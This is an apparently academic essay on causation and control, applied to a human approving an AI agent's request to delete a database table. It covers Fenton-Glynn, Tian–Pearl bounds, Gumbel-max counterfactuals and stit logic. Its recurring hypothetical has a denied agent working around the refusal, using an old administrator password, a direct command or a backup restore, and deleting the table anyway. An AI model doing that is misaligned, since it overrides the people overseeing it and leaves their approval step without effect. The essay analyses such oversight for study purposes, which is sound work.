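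A similar variable is legitimate if it stands for a separate event. Suppose an approval makes a server issue a one-time key, which the database checks before it deletes anything, and suppose a denied agent would have used an old administrator password. An engineer could cancel the key after an approval or issue one after a denial, so "the database accepted the key" is a separate variable from the approval. If we hold fixed that the agent didn't use the password, the approval is a cause, even though the database would have executed the same command after a denial. The test for any proposed variable is whether someone could set it without changing the person's answer.

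On the route view, whether an approval is a cause can depend on how the code is written. In one of the faulty workflows, the branch for rejected requests wrote the status "Approved". Suppose the branch for approved requests writes the same word in a separate line. A denial would then have worked through a different line of code, and if we hold the denial's line as not executed, the approval counts as a cause. If a programmer merged the two lines, the approval would stop being a cause, though no user would notice any difference. A defender of the route view has to accept this or explain why two lines of code don't make two routes.

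### Active paths and causal laws

Two other definitions also depend on the route but use the actual run differently. In *Actual causation by probabilistic active paths* (2011), Twardy and Korb offered one that again requires a background against which the supposed cause makes a difference. They restore the route variables' original probabilities, a step called a soft intervention, whereas Fenton-Glynn sets those variables to their actual values. Both the new background and the soft intervention must leave the outcome's probability unchanged, within a small tolerance.

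They analyse causal relevance, which includes lowering a chance as well as raising it. When a boulder falls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, they count the boulder as active even though it made survival less likely. Fenton-Glynn would say that the hiker survived despite the boulder, and would call something a cause only if it raised the chance of the outcome along a complete route.

The two definitions agree about the clean-up script but disagree about the failed command. A soft intervention restores the command's 0.90 chance of working and ignores the fact that it failed. The probability of deletion is still 0.95 with the approval and 0.50 without it, and the restored probability changes nothing, so the approval counts as relevant to a deletion that the nightly job carried out. Fenton-Glynn raises the same objection with a version of the mafia story in which neither gunman shoots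 and the police chief dies of a heart attack. Twardy and Korb's conditions still make Corleone's order relevant, by the same calculation as when Sonny kills him. Twardy, Korb and colleagues had conceded in an earlier preprint, *Token causation by probabilistic active paths* (2005), that the approach was open to some counterexamples because it did not explicitly consider causal processes. Ignoring what worked and what failed is a poor choice when an agent's detailed log records both.

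Beckers and Vennekens (2014), in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, start from causal laws. CP-logic is a formal language in which each law gives a condition and the effects that may follow, with their probabilities. For the old table there might be two:

(Deleted: 0.90) ← Approved

(Deleted: 0.30) ← not Approved.

As a run unfolds, it applies laws whose conditions hold and draws a result from each. To find out whether the approval caused the deletion, we replace the laws that matter to the actual story with the results they gave, strike out any irrelevant laws, and then suppose that there was no approval. The approval is a cause if the table now has some chance of surviving:

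P(not deleted | do(not approved)) > 0.

Different rules about which laws to fix and which to strike out give different definitions. Beckers and Vennekens's own rule fixes every law that the run applied and strikes out those that it had not applied when the outcome occurred but still could have. The workaround law stays because the approval had already made its condition impossible, so the run could no longer have applied it. The table's chance of surviving a denial is therefore 0.70, and the approval is a cause. For the clean-up script, the chance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the approval is still a cause. For the failed command, the chance is zero and the approval is not a cause, because the run had already drawn a deletion from the nightly job's law and the person's answer doesn't change that result.

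This rule gives a different answer from Fenton-Glynn's definition when the workaround is certain. The table then has no chance of surviving a denial, so under this rule the approval is not a cause. Beckers and Vennekens show how much the choice of rule can matter with a case in which an assassin poisons a victim's meal, a backup would otherwise have stepped in with probability r, and an unrelated murderer has poisoned the dessert. Their own rule gives the assassin a score of 1 − r. A production rule, based only on what brought about the death, gives 1. Plain dependence gives 0 because the dessert would have killed the victim anyway. They treat these as answers to different questions, each useful in some contexts. With a certain workaround, the production rule would give the same answer as Fenton-Glynn's definition, that the approval is a cause.

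CP-logic also gives a simple way to distinguish ignoring a denial from working around it. Software that never reads the answer has a single law, under which the command runs whenever the agent asks, and that law has already produced its result in the actual run. A workaround falls under a separate law that produced no result in that run. With a = d = 0.90, the chance that the table would survive a denial is therefore 0 if the software ignores the answer and 0.10 if the agent would have needed a workaround.

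The table below compares simple chance-raising with Fenton-Glynn's complete route, Twardy and Korb's active paths, and Beckers and Vennekens's own rule in CP-logic. Each entry shows whether the approval was a cause of the deletion or, for active paths, whether it was causally relevant.

| Case | a | d | Chance-raising | Complete route | Active paths | CP-logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old table, command works | 0.90 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (0.70) |
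| Clean-up script works | 0.50 | 0.81 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (0.19) |
| Command fails, nightly job deletes | 0.95 | 0.50 | Yes | No | Yes | No (0) |
| Workaround was certain | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No (0) |
| Software never reads the answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | No | No | No | No (0) |

A later paper, Beckers and Vennekens (2015), *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, lets a law carry an additional number for how often it ought to produce its effect. Its running example is an experiment in which a professor and an administrative assistant take the last two pens from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants may take them. Most people in the experiment saw the professor as much more of a cause than the assistant. If we say that a refused agent ought to leave the table alone, the 0.81 is replaced by a figure near zero, and the score for approving the script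 rises from 0.19 to nearly 1. The higher score measures how much difference a refusal would have made with an obedient agent rather than the actual one, which may be closer to what people have in mind when they hold an approver to account.

### Which variables belong in the model

The most serious objection to the route view is that its verdicts depend on which variables we include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if a model leaves out whether each rock hit the bottle, Fenton-Glynn's definition wrongly makes Billy's stray throw a cause. The same problem arises with the failed command. In a model with only the answer, the nightly job and the table, the approval raises the chance of deletion from 0.50 to 0.95, or to 1 once we add what the job did. Neither version includes the command's failure, so an investigator whose log left it out would blame the approver.

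Fenton-Glynn answers with further conditions on acceptable models. The values of each variable must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. The model's probabilities must be the true chances that would result from intervening, and the model must leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously. A positive verdict must also be stable, meaning that no richer acceptable model overturns it. The investigator's model fails this last condition, because adding a variable for whether the command worked reverses the verdict.

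Negative verdicts need no such protection, since something is a cause if it qualifies in even one acceptable model. Suppose that if the direct command were unavailable, a refused agent would restore the database from an old file, and that this would remove the table 60% of the time. If the model includes only the direct command as a workaround and we hold it off, the chance of deletion is 0.50 with approval and 0.60 with denial, so the approval doesn't qualify as a cause. If we add the old file to the model and hold off both workarounds, the chances are 0.50 and 0, and the approval does qualify. Leaving out a workaround can therefore hide a real cause, while leaving out a failure can make an approval look like a cause when it wasn't one. Engineers can look for missing workarounds by restarting the agent, refusing the request and blocking every alternative they know of. If the table is still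 deleted, the deletion happened by a route missing from the model.

Definitions of causation also differ on which values we may hold fixed. Fenton-Glynn follows the original Halpern–Pearl definition in allowing values that never occurred. Suppose two reviewers approve a command and either approval alone would have released it. Under the original definition, each approval is a cause, because we may hold the other reviewer's decision fixed at a refusal, and the release then depends on the remaining approval. Halpern's modified definition allows only actual values, so the two approvals are a cause together, but neither is a cause alone.

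If we can imagine values other than the actual ones, something can count as a cause even though it played no part in the outcome. In Halpern's example, one person loads a second person's gun, the second person doesn't shoot, and a third person shoots a prisoner dead. The original definition makes loading the unused gun a cause of death, because it would have mattered if the second person had fired and the third hadn't. The same problem arises if someone approves an agent's access to a database, nobody ever asks the agent to delete anything, and the nightly job removes a table. The approval satisfies Fenton-Glynn's inequalities if we imagine a request and no nightly job. Adding a variable for whether the agent's access ever touched the table removes the problem, and the stability condition requires us to add it. Halpern's restriction to actual values solves the problem without the extra variable,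 as does the Stanford Encyclopedia's simplified version of Fenton-Glynn's definition, which also uses only actual values.

These conditions still require some judgement. Fenton-Glynn grants that deciding which possibilities are serious may be vague and subjective, but replies that definitions for cases without chance have the same problem. Agents are easier than most subjects in one respect, because their logs usually record each tool call and its result. The logs help much less with what happens before a tool call, where an approval and an earlier instruction may both influence a single draw, with no intermediate event to assign to either route.

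### A yes without degrees

Fenton-Glynn's definition gives the same answer whether a refusal would almost certainly have saved the table or almost certainly would not have. Twardy and Korb found this kind of answer unsatisfying in their own account. They consider a measure that passes if at least one vote counts in favour, where each favourable vote has a 10% chance of counting against. With two voters in favour, each vote raises the chance of passing by 0.09, or by 0.90 if we suppose that the other person voted no. With more voters, each vote is still a cause if we suppose that enough of the others voted no, but that situation becomes far-fetched. With ten voters, the situation might require only four favourable votes, which has a probability of about 0.00014. Twardy and Korb conclude that a yes-or-no answer about causation needs to be accompanied by a measure of causal strength.

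A defender can reply that whether each candidate event deleted the table is a yes-or-no question, and that anyone who wants to know how much the approver's answer mattered can look at a and d. That seems right, but the owner may also want to know whether a refusal would have saved this table on this occasion. The owner can't learn that from a list of the steps the agent took after the approval.

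## The view that each run has a fact about what a refusal would have done

On this view, the owner's question has a right answer even if nobody can find it. With a = 0.90 and d = 0.30, a refusal would have prevented between 67% and 78% of the deletions that follow an approval. The two chances alone don't narrow the range further.

### Moving the chance into the background

Pearl and Halpern arrive at this view by changing where the randomness sits in the model. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe the usual form. Each variable has an equation that calculates its value from its causes and from a noise variable, which stands for whatever else could tip the result. For an approval and an outcome, the equation is

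E = f(A, U).

The noise U might include the sampler's random numbers, the load on the server and whether a file is locked. The person's answer does not affect it. Once U has a definite value u, f(1, u) and f(0, u) are also fixed, so the run has one result it would reach after an approval and one after a denial, though only one of them happens. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, note that Halpern calls a value of the noise a "context", because in a deterministic model it determines everything else.

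A probability distribution over U represents our ignorance of which run we are in. There are four kinds of run: the agent deletes the table whatever the person answers, only if the person approves, only if the person denies, or in neither case. If the person approves and the agent deletes the table, the run is one of the first two kinds, but we don't know whether the agent would also have deleted the table after a denial.

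### How often a refusal would have saved the table

Write E₁ for the result a run would have after an approval and E₀ for its result after a denial. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, work with three quantities:

- The probability of necessity is P(E₀ = 0 | A = 1, E = 1). Given an approval and a deletion, it is the probability that a denial would have prevented the deletion.
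- The probability of sufficiency is P(E₁ = 1 | A = 0, E = 0). Given a denial and a surviving table, it is the probability that an approval would have led to a deletion.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(E₁ = 1, E₀ = 0). It is the proportion of all runs in which the table goes if the person approves and survives if the person denies.

The owner wants the probability of necessity. Experiments can't measure it directly, because no run receives both answers, but they do limit it. Suppose an experimenter sets the answers by coin toss, and let n be the proportion of runs in which the table goes only if the person approves. Approval leads to deletion in a proportion a of runs, so a − n of them must be runs in which the table goes whatever the answer. Denial leads to deletion in a proportion d, which leaves d − a + n for the runs in which the table goes only after a denial. The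 rest, 1 − d − n, are runs in which it always survives. None of these proportions can be negative, so

max(0, a − d) ≤ n ≤ min(a, 1 − d).

Dividing by a gives the limits on the probability of necessity. For the old table, n lies between 0.60 and 0.70, and the probability of necessity lies between

0.60 / 0.90 = 0.667 and 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.778.

The probability of sufficiency lies between 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.857 and 1. Tian and Pearl show that limits of this kind can't be tightened without further assumptions.

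The lower limit, (a − d) / a, is the excess fraction. Epidemiologists often read it as the probability that an exposure caused a case of disease. Tian and Pearl object that this reading needs two assumptions that people rarely state: that nothing affects both the exposure and the disease, and that the exposure never protects anyone, which they call monotonicity. They also mention that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk. If nothing distorts the comparison, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half, so the rule is a cautious version of "more probable than not". The old-table approval tripled the chance of deletion, so it would meet this requirement.

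Monotonicity is doubtful for agents, because approval can prevent a table from being deleted. An agent with permission to delete one table may check first, find that another program uses it, and stop. If denied permission, the same agent may write a script that deletes every table nobody has read for a year, without checking first. The case for 0.667 as the exact answer therefore depends on how this agent behaves.

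How much this matters depends on the chances. When a is at least d, the gap between the limits is min(d, 1 − a) / a, which is 0.11 for the old table. The gap is zero if approval makes the outcome certain or denial makes it impossible. It is widest when a and d are both 0.50, where the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1. Approvals then make no difference to the number of deletions, but a refusal might still have prevented every deletion that followed an approval, provided that approval saved an equal number of other tables.

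Someone who knows more about the situation can narrow the limits. Suppose the 0.30 is an average over two equally common kinds of job, one in which a denied agent finds a workaround 60% of the time and one in which it never does, while a is 0.90 in both. The upper limit then falls from 0.778 to 0.722. If the log also records which kind of job this was, the probability of necessity is 1 for the kind without workarounds and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the other. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this idea, using whatever part of the causal structure an investigator knows to rule out some of the possibilities that Tian and Pearl's limits allow.

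Reviewers' choices can distort the calculation. In the earlier mix of urgent and routine requests, the table was deleted after 50% of the logged denials, although d was 0.40. Suppose that a is 0.90 throughout. Using the logged rate in the excess fraction gives (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.90 = 0.444. Tian and Pearl's correction divides the difference between the logged rate and d by the proportion of all requests that ended in both approval and deletion, here 0.45. This adds 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.222 and raises the lower limit to 0.667. The corrected limit is higher because the reviewers mostly approved routine requests, for which a refusal would usually have prevented the deletion.

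### What the probability of necessity leaves out

A low probability of necessity doesn't mean that the approval did nothing. If a persistent agent would certainly have found a workaround, the probability is zero, even though the approved command deleted the table. Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a bank that checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women and turns down anyone it doesn't check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank turns her down without checking it. The probability of necessity is 0.045 for her sex, because a man with her credit would probably have been checked and turned down anyway. It is 0.18 for her credit, although her credit played no part in the decision. If the evidence included the fact that she wasn't checked, the figure for her credit would fall to zero, but the figure for her sex would stay at around 0.05.

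Pearl has a separate quantity, the probability of actual causation, for the route. For each value of the noise, we check whether the approval meets a deterministic definition of an actual cause, such as Halpern's. We then add up the probabilities, given the evidence, of the values for which it does. For the old table the total is 1, because in every run that fits the log, the approved command deleted it and no workaround had begun.

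The two quantities differ more clearly in the case of the nightly job, where the approved command had a 0.90 chance of working and the later job a 0.50 chance. Someone who knows only that the person approved and the table is gone should give a probability of 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947 that the approval was an actual cause, and 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.474 that a refusal would have saved the table. If they learn from the log that the command worked, these probabilities become 1 and 0.50. If they learn that it failed, both become zero.

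Urbaniak and colleagues propose a graded score that combines the two ideas. Halpern's definition requires only one suitable set of facts to hold fixed, but the new score averages over many sets, using weights that the analyst chooses. They apply it to a story in which one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties the canteen. If the traveller drank first and died of cyanide, Pearl's quantity is 1 for the poisoner and 0 for the other enemy, whereas the new score is 1/3 for the poisoner and 5/24 for the other. The second enemy's score is positive because emptying the canteen would have mattered under some of the arrangements in the average. The analyst chooses those arrangements, so the owner can't learn from the score what would have happened in this run. Urbaniak and colleagues tested the method on standard causal puzzles, an epidemic simulation and an automated valuation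 model, but not on language models.

### The same chances under different couplings

We need a coupling to get a single figure between 0.667 and 0.778. A coupling is an assumption about how the random draws in the actual run relate to those in the run that would have followed a denial. Here are three ways to build an agent with a = 0.90 and d = 0.30.

Under shared noise, the system draws one number between 0 and 1. The agent deletes the table if the number is below 0.90 after an approval, or below 0.30 after a refusal. If the person approved and the agent deleted the table, the number was below 0.90, and a refusal would have saved the table if the number was above 0.30. The probability of that is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.667.

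With fresh draws, the system uses one number after an approval and an unrelated one after a denial. The result of an approved run then gives no information about what would have happened after a denial, and the probability of necessity is 1 − d = 0.70. Under opposed noise, the system draws one number for both cases and deletes the table after a denial only if the number is above 0.70, so a number that leads to deletion after an approval tends to leave the table intact after a denial.

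| Coupling | Goes either way | Goes only if approved | Goes only if denied | Survives either way | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise | 300 | 600 | 0 | 100 | 0.667 |
| Fresh draws | 270 | 630 | 30 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Opposed noise | 200 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 0.778 |

The middle four columns show the number of runs out of a thousand. An engineer would see the same two deletion rates from all three agents, no matter how many times they were restarted. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot test assumptions of this kind, and that such assumptions therefore have to make causal sense.

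They show how an innocent-looking choice can fail that standard. Suppose an agent has four possible actions, with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and takes action 2. In a different situation, the probabilities would have been 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A common type of sampler lays the actions end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one on which a random point lands. Since the agent took action 2, the point landed between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the new probabilities, action 3 covers that part of the line, but action 4 would cover it if the programmer had listed action 4 before action 3. The order of the list therefore decides what the agent would have done, even though it doesn't affect any of the probabilities. Action 3 is also a strange answer, because the change made it less likely and left action 2 as likely as before.

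### Gumbel-max noise

Oberst and Sontag rule out that strange answer with a condition they call counterfactual stability. A change in the situation can switch the choice to another option only if it multiplies that option's probability by a larger factor than the original choice's. In the example, the factors are 1 for action 2, 0.83 for action 3 and 2.5 for action 4, so the choice can switch from action 2 to action 4, but not to action 3.

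Gumbel-max sampling satisfies the condition. It scores each option by adding a separate random number to the logarithm of the option's probability, then picks the option with the highest score. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a number below x is exp(−exp(−x)). With this distribution, the chance of picking each option is exactly its original probability.

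The agent in the earlier example had a 70% chance of emptying a cache, a 20% chance of asking to delete an old table and a 10% chance of doing something else. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Adding random numbers of 0.10, 1.90 and 0.80 gives scores of −0.26, 0.29 and −1.50, so the agent asks to delete the table. If different instructions had made the probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, the same random numbers would have given scores of −0.59, 0.70 and −0.81, and the agent would still have asked. With other random numbers, the new instructions could have changed the choice from asking to doing something else, because the probability of doing something else doubled while that of asking rose by only half. They could not have changed it from asking to emptying the cache, because the probability of emptying the cache fell.

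With only two options, stability implies monotonicity. If we treat "deleted" and "not deleted" as a single two-way draw, Gumbel-max therefore gives 0.667 for the old table. For the clumsy clean-up script, where a is 0.50 and d is 0.81, it gives zero, which means that a refusal would never have saved a table that the script deleted. This is hard to believe, because whether the script works and whether a direct command would have worked seem to be separate matters of chance. Fresh draws would give 0.19. Stability keeps one draw from changing without reason, but it is less convincing as a rule when it links two unrelated draws.

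Gumbel-max is also not the only method that satisfies stability. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, defend Gumbel-max on other grounds. If a model chooses among more than two options by adding independent random numbers from one distribution to fixed scores, and its choices have the probabilities that language models use, the distribution must be Gumbel. They admit that the first assumption can be rejected. Chatzi and colleagues also acknowledge that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

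### Replaying a language model's luck

Two research groups independently used Gumbel-max in 2024 to work out what a language model would have written. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token. To see what would have followed a different word, they change the word and run the network on the new text. They reuse the old random numbers at each later position, so they get one definite continuation.

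In their example, a model writes a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds an island of gold but ends up losing everything. When they change her name to Maeve and draw new random numbers, the story diverges from the original after a few words. With the old random numbers, it stays the same for longer, but the new name still changes the probabilities enough to change the ending. Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back.

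They then took answers to 2,000 questions from two models with about 8 billion parameters each, changed one token in the first or second half of each answer, and regenerated the rest. Reusing the random numbers kept the new text closer to the original than drawing fresh ones did. This was true for both Gumbel-max and the sampler that lays tokens along a line, but Gumbel-max kept the text closer. This closeness shows that the method does what its designers intended, but it isn't evidence that the model would have written the replayed text, because models in ordinary use may have a different sampler.

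Ravfogel and colleagues start with finished text whose random numbers nobody stored. At each position, they know which token had the highest score. They draw a plausible value for that score and a lower one for every other token, then subtract the network's contribution from each score to get the random numbers. Many sets of random numbers would have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of alternatives. For an approved run, the proportion of replays in which the table survives when the approval is replaced with a denial would estimate the probability of necessity under this coupling.

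Their own aim was to find the side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The edited model wrote Rome in 54.6% of them and Paris in the rest, and it often changed unrelated details. The same edit changed roughly 10–15% of the text in sentences that began with words from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with the Louvre.

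### Why token-level replay suits agents poorly

A denial changes much more of the text than swapping a captain's name does. The agent reads a refusal where it would have read the command's result. Each random number is tied to a position in the text, so a number that helped pick a file name after the approval may help pick a word in an apology after the denial. Once the two texts no longer line up, the old numbers are little help in predicting what the agent would do. Over a long run, the replay should behave much like a fresh draw, with a probability of necessity close to 0.70.

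An approved run can also be shorter than the run a refusal would have produced. The agent that deletes the old table may report success and stop, but if denied, it might have worked for another hundred steps. The tokens in the actual run contain no information about the random numbers for those steps, so Ravfogel and colleagues' method draws new ones when it reaches the end of the original text.

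A further difficulty is that the same token can mean different things in different situations, as Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. In their example, an agent in a text game sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing the lion. Replaying the random numbers makes the agent more likely to pick 2 again, which turns a cautious agent into a reckless one. If the new situation offers more options than the old one, the extra options have no random numbers to replay. Pona and colleagues had to fill the gap with zeros when they tested the token-level method.

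Their alternative preserves an action's meaning rather than its exact tokens. They give the observed action a label, such as "cautious", infer the noise behind that label, and then look for actions in the new situation that fit. They took 250 short biographies written by GPT2-XL, changed the model's internal treatment of gender, and checked whether each person's most likely profession stayed the same. The profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token-level replay. For the emotion expressed in online comments, the figures were 2% and 32%. The comparison favours their method, which was designed to preserve the label that the test checks, but it also shows that token-level replay often fails to preserve meaning.

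For approvals, the useful label might be how determined the agent is to get rid of the table. Suppose half of runs are determined, with a = 0.95 and d = 0.50, and half are relaxed, with a = 0.85 and d = 0.10. The averages are still 0.90 and 0.30. If we keep the agent's attitude fixed and redraw everything else, the probability of necessity is 0.69. With a different label, such as how carefully the agent checks before deleting, the probability could change again. Choosing the label means deciding which features of this run would have stayed the same after a refusal, which is most of what the owner was asking.

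### "Would" and "might"

All of these methods assume that each run has a fact about what would have happened if the person had refused. Lewis's work on conditionals suggests that there may be no such fact. If the person had denied the request, the agent would still have had a 30% chance of deleting the table, so the table might have been deleted. That makes it false that the table would have survived. It is also false that the table would have been deleted, because it had a 70% chance of surviving. The only claim that remains true is that the table would have had that 70% chance if the person had refused.

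The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended the opposite principle, that either the table would have survived or it would have gone, although it may be indeterminate which. Ordinary judgments of probability support this. If the approver says, "The table would have survived if I had refused," someone who knows that d is 0.30 will think this about 70% likely to be true. Lewis's argument implies that they should be certain it is false. A defender can add that "might" often expresses ignorance, so "It might have gone" would mean only that, for all we know, it would have.

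The problem with this defence is that it is hard to find anything that could make one answer true. In the approved run, the agent never drew an action after a refusal, and nothing in that run seems to determine what it would have drawn. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, traces such objections from Lewis to a current dispute in medical statistics. If a patient gets no treatment and doesn't recover, a deterministic model has to contain a hidden value that settles whether treatment would have cured this patient. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, whom Beckers quotes, see "serious philosophical objections" to treating such outcomes as real, and note that conditions arising after the treatment can also affect the result.

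Beckers allows an equation to have several possible results for the same inputs. When we ask what would have happened under a different answer, any equation whose inputs stay the same keeps its actual result, while the others could give any result they permit. The nightly job never reads the person's answer, so if it deleted the table after the approved command failed, it would also have deleted it after a denial. For the old table, the agent would have read different text, so the table could have either survived or been deleted. This approach seems sensible because it keeps what the run revealed and doesn't invent a result for a draw that never took place. The idea also has some precedent in the deterministic tradition. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) finds a hint of it in a 2000 paper by Halpern, and *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal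 Models* (2025) carries it over to the definition of actual causes.

Both sides of the dispute can reasonably use 0.70 for the old table. Lewis would read it as the chance of surviving that the table would have had if the human had refused. Someone who believes there is a hidden fact about what would have happened, but sees no link between the two draws, would read it as the probability that the table would have survived.

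### Whether a stored seed settles the matter

Software rarely uses true chance. A sampler usually takes its numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which calculates a sequence from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the agent's developers stored the seed, they could go back to the request, enter a denial, let the program continue and see whether the table survives.

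The developers would need more than the seed. Chatzi and colleagues point out that restarting a model with the same seed on a longer text doesn't reproduce the original random draws, because the random sequence starts over instead of continuing from where it was. The developers would need the generator's state at the moment the human's answer arrived, along with the sampler's code, the server's rounding and the contents of the database. With all of that, the program can continue in only one way, and nobody has to choose a coupling because the code already contains one.

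The premise of Lewis's argument is then false, because no chance remained when the person answered. The 30% was the probability that someone who couldn't see the generator should have assigned. This deterministic picture seems correct for a program running on isolated hardware.

But "if the person had denied the request" doesn't specify what the agent would have read. The person might have typed "No" or "No, finance still uses that table", and might have answered a minute later. Each version gives the network a different text, and Captain Maeve's story shows that a small change can have a large effect. The table might survive the replay with one wording and be lost with another. If it survived after 70 of 100 ordinary refusals, the seed would fix the outcome for each refusal, but the owner would again have only a 0.70 probability that a refusal would have saved the table. A Reject button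 that always sends the same message avoids most of this problem, because there is only one refusal to replay.

Even there, a replay in which the table survives may show only that the next few random numbers happened to be favorable. The person deciding couldn't see those numbers. At that moment, a refusal gave the table a 70% chance of surviving, whatever the generator was about to produce.

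## The view that control is the power to prevent

The approver had that 70% before the agent did anything more, and would have had it whichever answer they gave. If control is the power to prevent, the 70% measures the approver's control, and what caused this particular deletion is a separate question.

Under the route view, the verdict on an approval is the same whether d is 0.01 or 0.99. But the approver could almost certainly have saved the table if d was 0.01 and almost certainly couldn't have if it was 0.99, and that difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether an approval step is worth having. Whether the approved command happens to succeed, however, seems irrelevant to control. If the command had failed and the table had survived, the approval wouldn't have caused a deletion, but the approver would have had the same power to prevent one when they answered.

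A power can also matter when nobody uses it. Baum and Laux consider a supervisor who watches a system and deliberately doesn't intervene. The output is the same as if nobody had been watching, but the supervisor would have stopped a bad one. They say this changes the output's "modal profile", meaning what would have happened if things had gone differently.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define two positions that a person can hold in relation to a process. The person is a gate if the process can't produce an output without their contribution. The person is a switch if the process produces an output in every default course of events, meaning every course in which nobody outside the process steps in, and the person's intervention prevents, changes or overrides that output in at least one other course. For example, a person is a gate if a computer acts only once they approve, and a switch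 if it acts unless they veto it within a limited time.

If the output in question is the deletion of the old table, the approver isn't a gate, because the agent deletes the table in 30% of runs after a denial. The approver isn't a switch either. By default the agent stops and waits, and even if we count what it does after a denial as the default, it deletes the table in only 30% of those runs, while the definition requires all of them. The second condition has the opposite problem of being too easy to meet. It requires only one course of events in which the intervention works, so a veto that works once in a thousand times would pass.

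The software pauses the run until the person answers, so the table stays safe for as long as they say nothing. Either a yes or a no lets the agent continue, so silence protects the table better than a refusal does, though it also stops the agent's other work. This helps to explain how an approver can look like a gate in a diagram of the software without being one for the table.

One possible repair is to draw the process more narrowly. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where we draw the process's boundaries. Their example is a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the same driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. Likewise, the approver is a gate for the approved command, which is what an engineer testing the block needs to know. But the owner cares about the table, so the boundary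 has to include every way it could be deleted.

Another repair appears in one of their footnotes, where a person counts as a gate for a particular output if their contribution was a necessary part of the chain that produced it. The approver of the old table qualifies, because the command couldn't have run without the approval. They would still qualify if d were 0.99, so this repair amounts to the route view.

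The more promising repair is to treat being a gate as a matter of degree. We state how often no deletion follows a denial, rather than requiring that none ever can. For the approver of the old table, the figure is 70%. This gives up the clean categories but keeps the idea that made them attractive, and logicians have already worked out how to state that idea precisely.

### Ensuring an outcome with probability p

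In stit logics (short for "sees to it that"), a person sees to a result if their choice guarantees it and it wasn't already certain. By that standard the reviewer sees to nothing, because neither approving nor refusing guarantees a result. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen, 2011) adds probabilities for what the person believes others will choose, and defines an attempt as the choice that maximises the chance of success. A reviewer who refuses because they think refusal is most likely to save the table is therefore attempting to save it, even with the clumsy clean-up script, where a refusal makes deletion more likely.

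Other logics describe what people are able to bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic has a formula meaning that a group has a strategy which achieves a goal against the worst possible response from everyone else. Bulling and Jamroga, in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, find this too severe for many purposes, since the others may be friendly, indifferent or simply not able to do their worst. They add a prediction of how the others will behave. In their notation,

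⟨⟨A⟩⟩ᵖ γ holds in state q, given the prediction ω, if and only if A has a strategy s with success(s, ω, q, γ) ≥ p.

Here A is a person or group, γ is the goal, ω gives the probabilities of the others' actions, and "success" is the probability that γ comes true when A follows s and the others act according to ω. In one example, two players each choose between two moves, and their combined moves determine which of two results occurs. The first player can't guarantee either result, because the second can always prevent it. But if the second player is known to make one of the moves with probability 0.7, the first can bring about whichever result they prefer with the same probability.

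For the old table, A is the approver, γ is "the table survives", and ω is the agent's policy. The approver has two strategies:

P(survives | do(approve)) = 1 − a = 0.10

P(survives | do(deny)) = 1 − d = 0.70.

The formula is true for every p up to 0.70 and false above that, so the approver can secure the table's survival with probability 0.70. By approving, they can secure its deletion with probability 0.90. These probabilities add up to 1.60. If nobody read the answer, a and d would be equal and the sum would be exactly 1. The extra 0.60, which is a − d, comes from the approver's ability to influence the result in either direction.

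The definition requires only that some strategy works, so the strategy needn't be a refusal. With the clean-up script, a is 0.50 and d is 0.81, so the approver can secure survival with probability 0.50, but only by saying yes. A reviewer who doesn't know this can't use that power. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) compares such a person to someone who knows that some password will open a locked safe but not which one. Logicians handle this by requiring the same choice in situations that the person can't tell apart. Suppose again that 90% of requests are like the one for the old table and 10% are like the one for the script. A reviewer who can't distinguish them does best to refuse them all, which saves 64.9% of the tables. A reviewer who can distinguish them does best to approve the scripts and refuse the rest, which saves 68%. Better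 information therefore increases the power to prevent, even though the agent and the buttons are the same.

### The agent's policy or the worst policy

The figure of 0.70 depends on the agent's actual policy, an assumption that the standard version of the probabilistic logic drops. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes this version, in which A must have a strategy that achieves the goal with the required probability against every strategy the others could follow.

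This can reverse the advice. Suppose the agent with the clean-up script can make at most one attempt at the direct command, which succeeds 90% of the time. The worst policy always makes that attempt after a denial, so the table survives with probability 0.10. After an approval, the worst policy runs the script and then turns to the direct command if the script fails, so the table survives with probability

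0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05.

Against the worst policy the reviewer should refuse. Against the actual policy they should approve.

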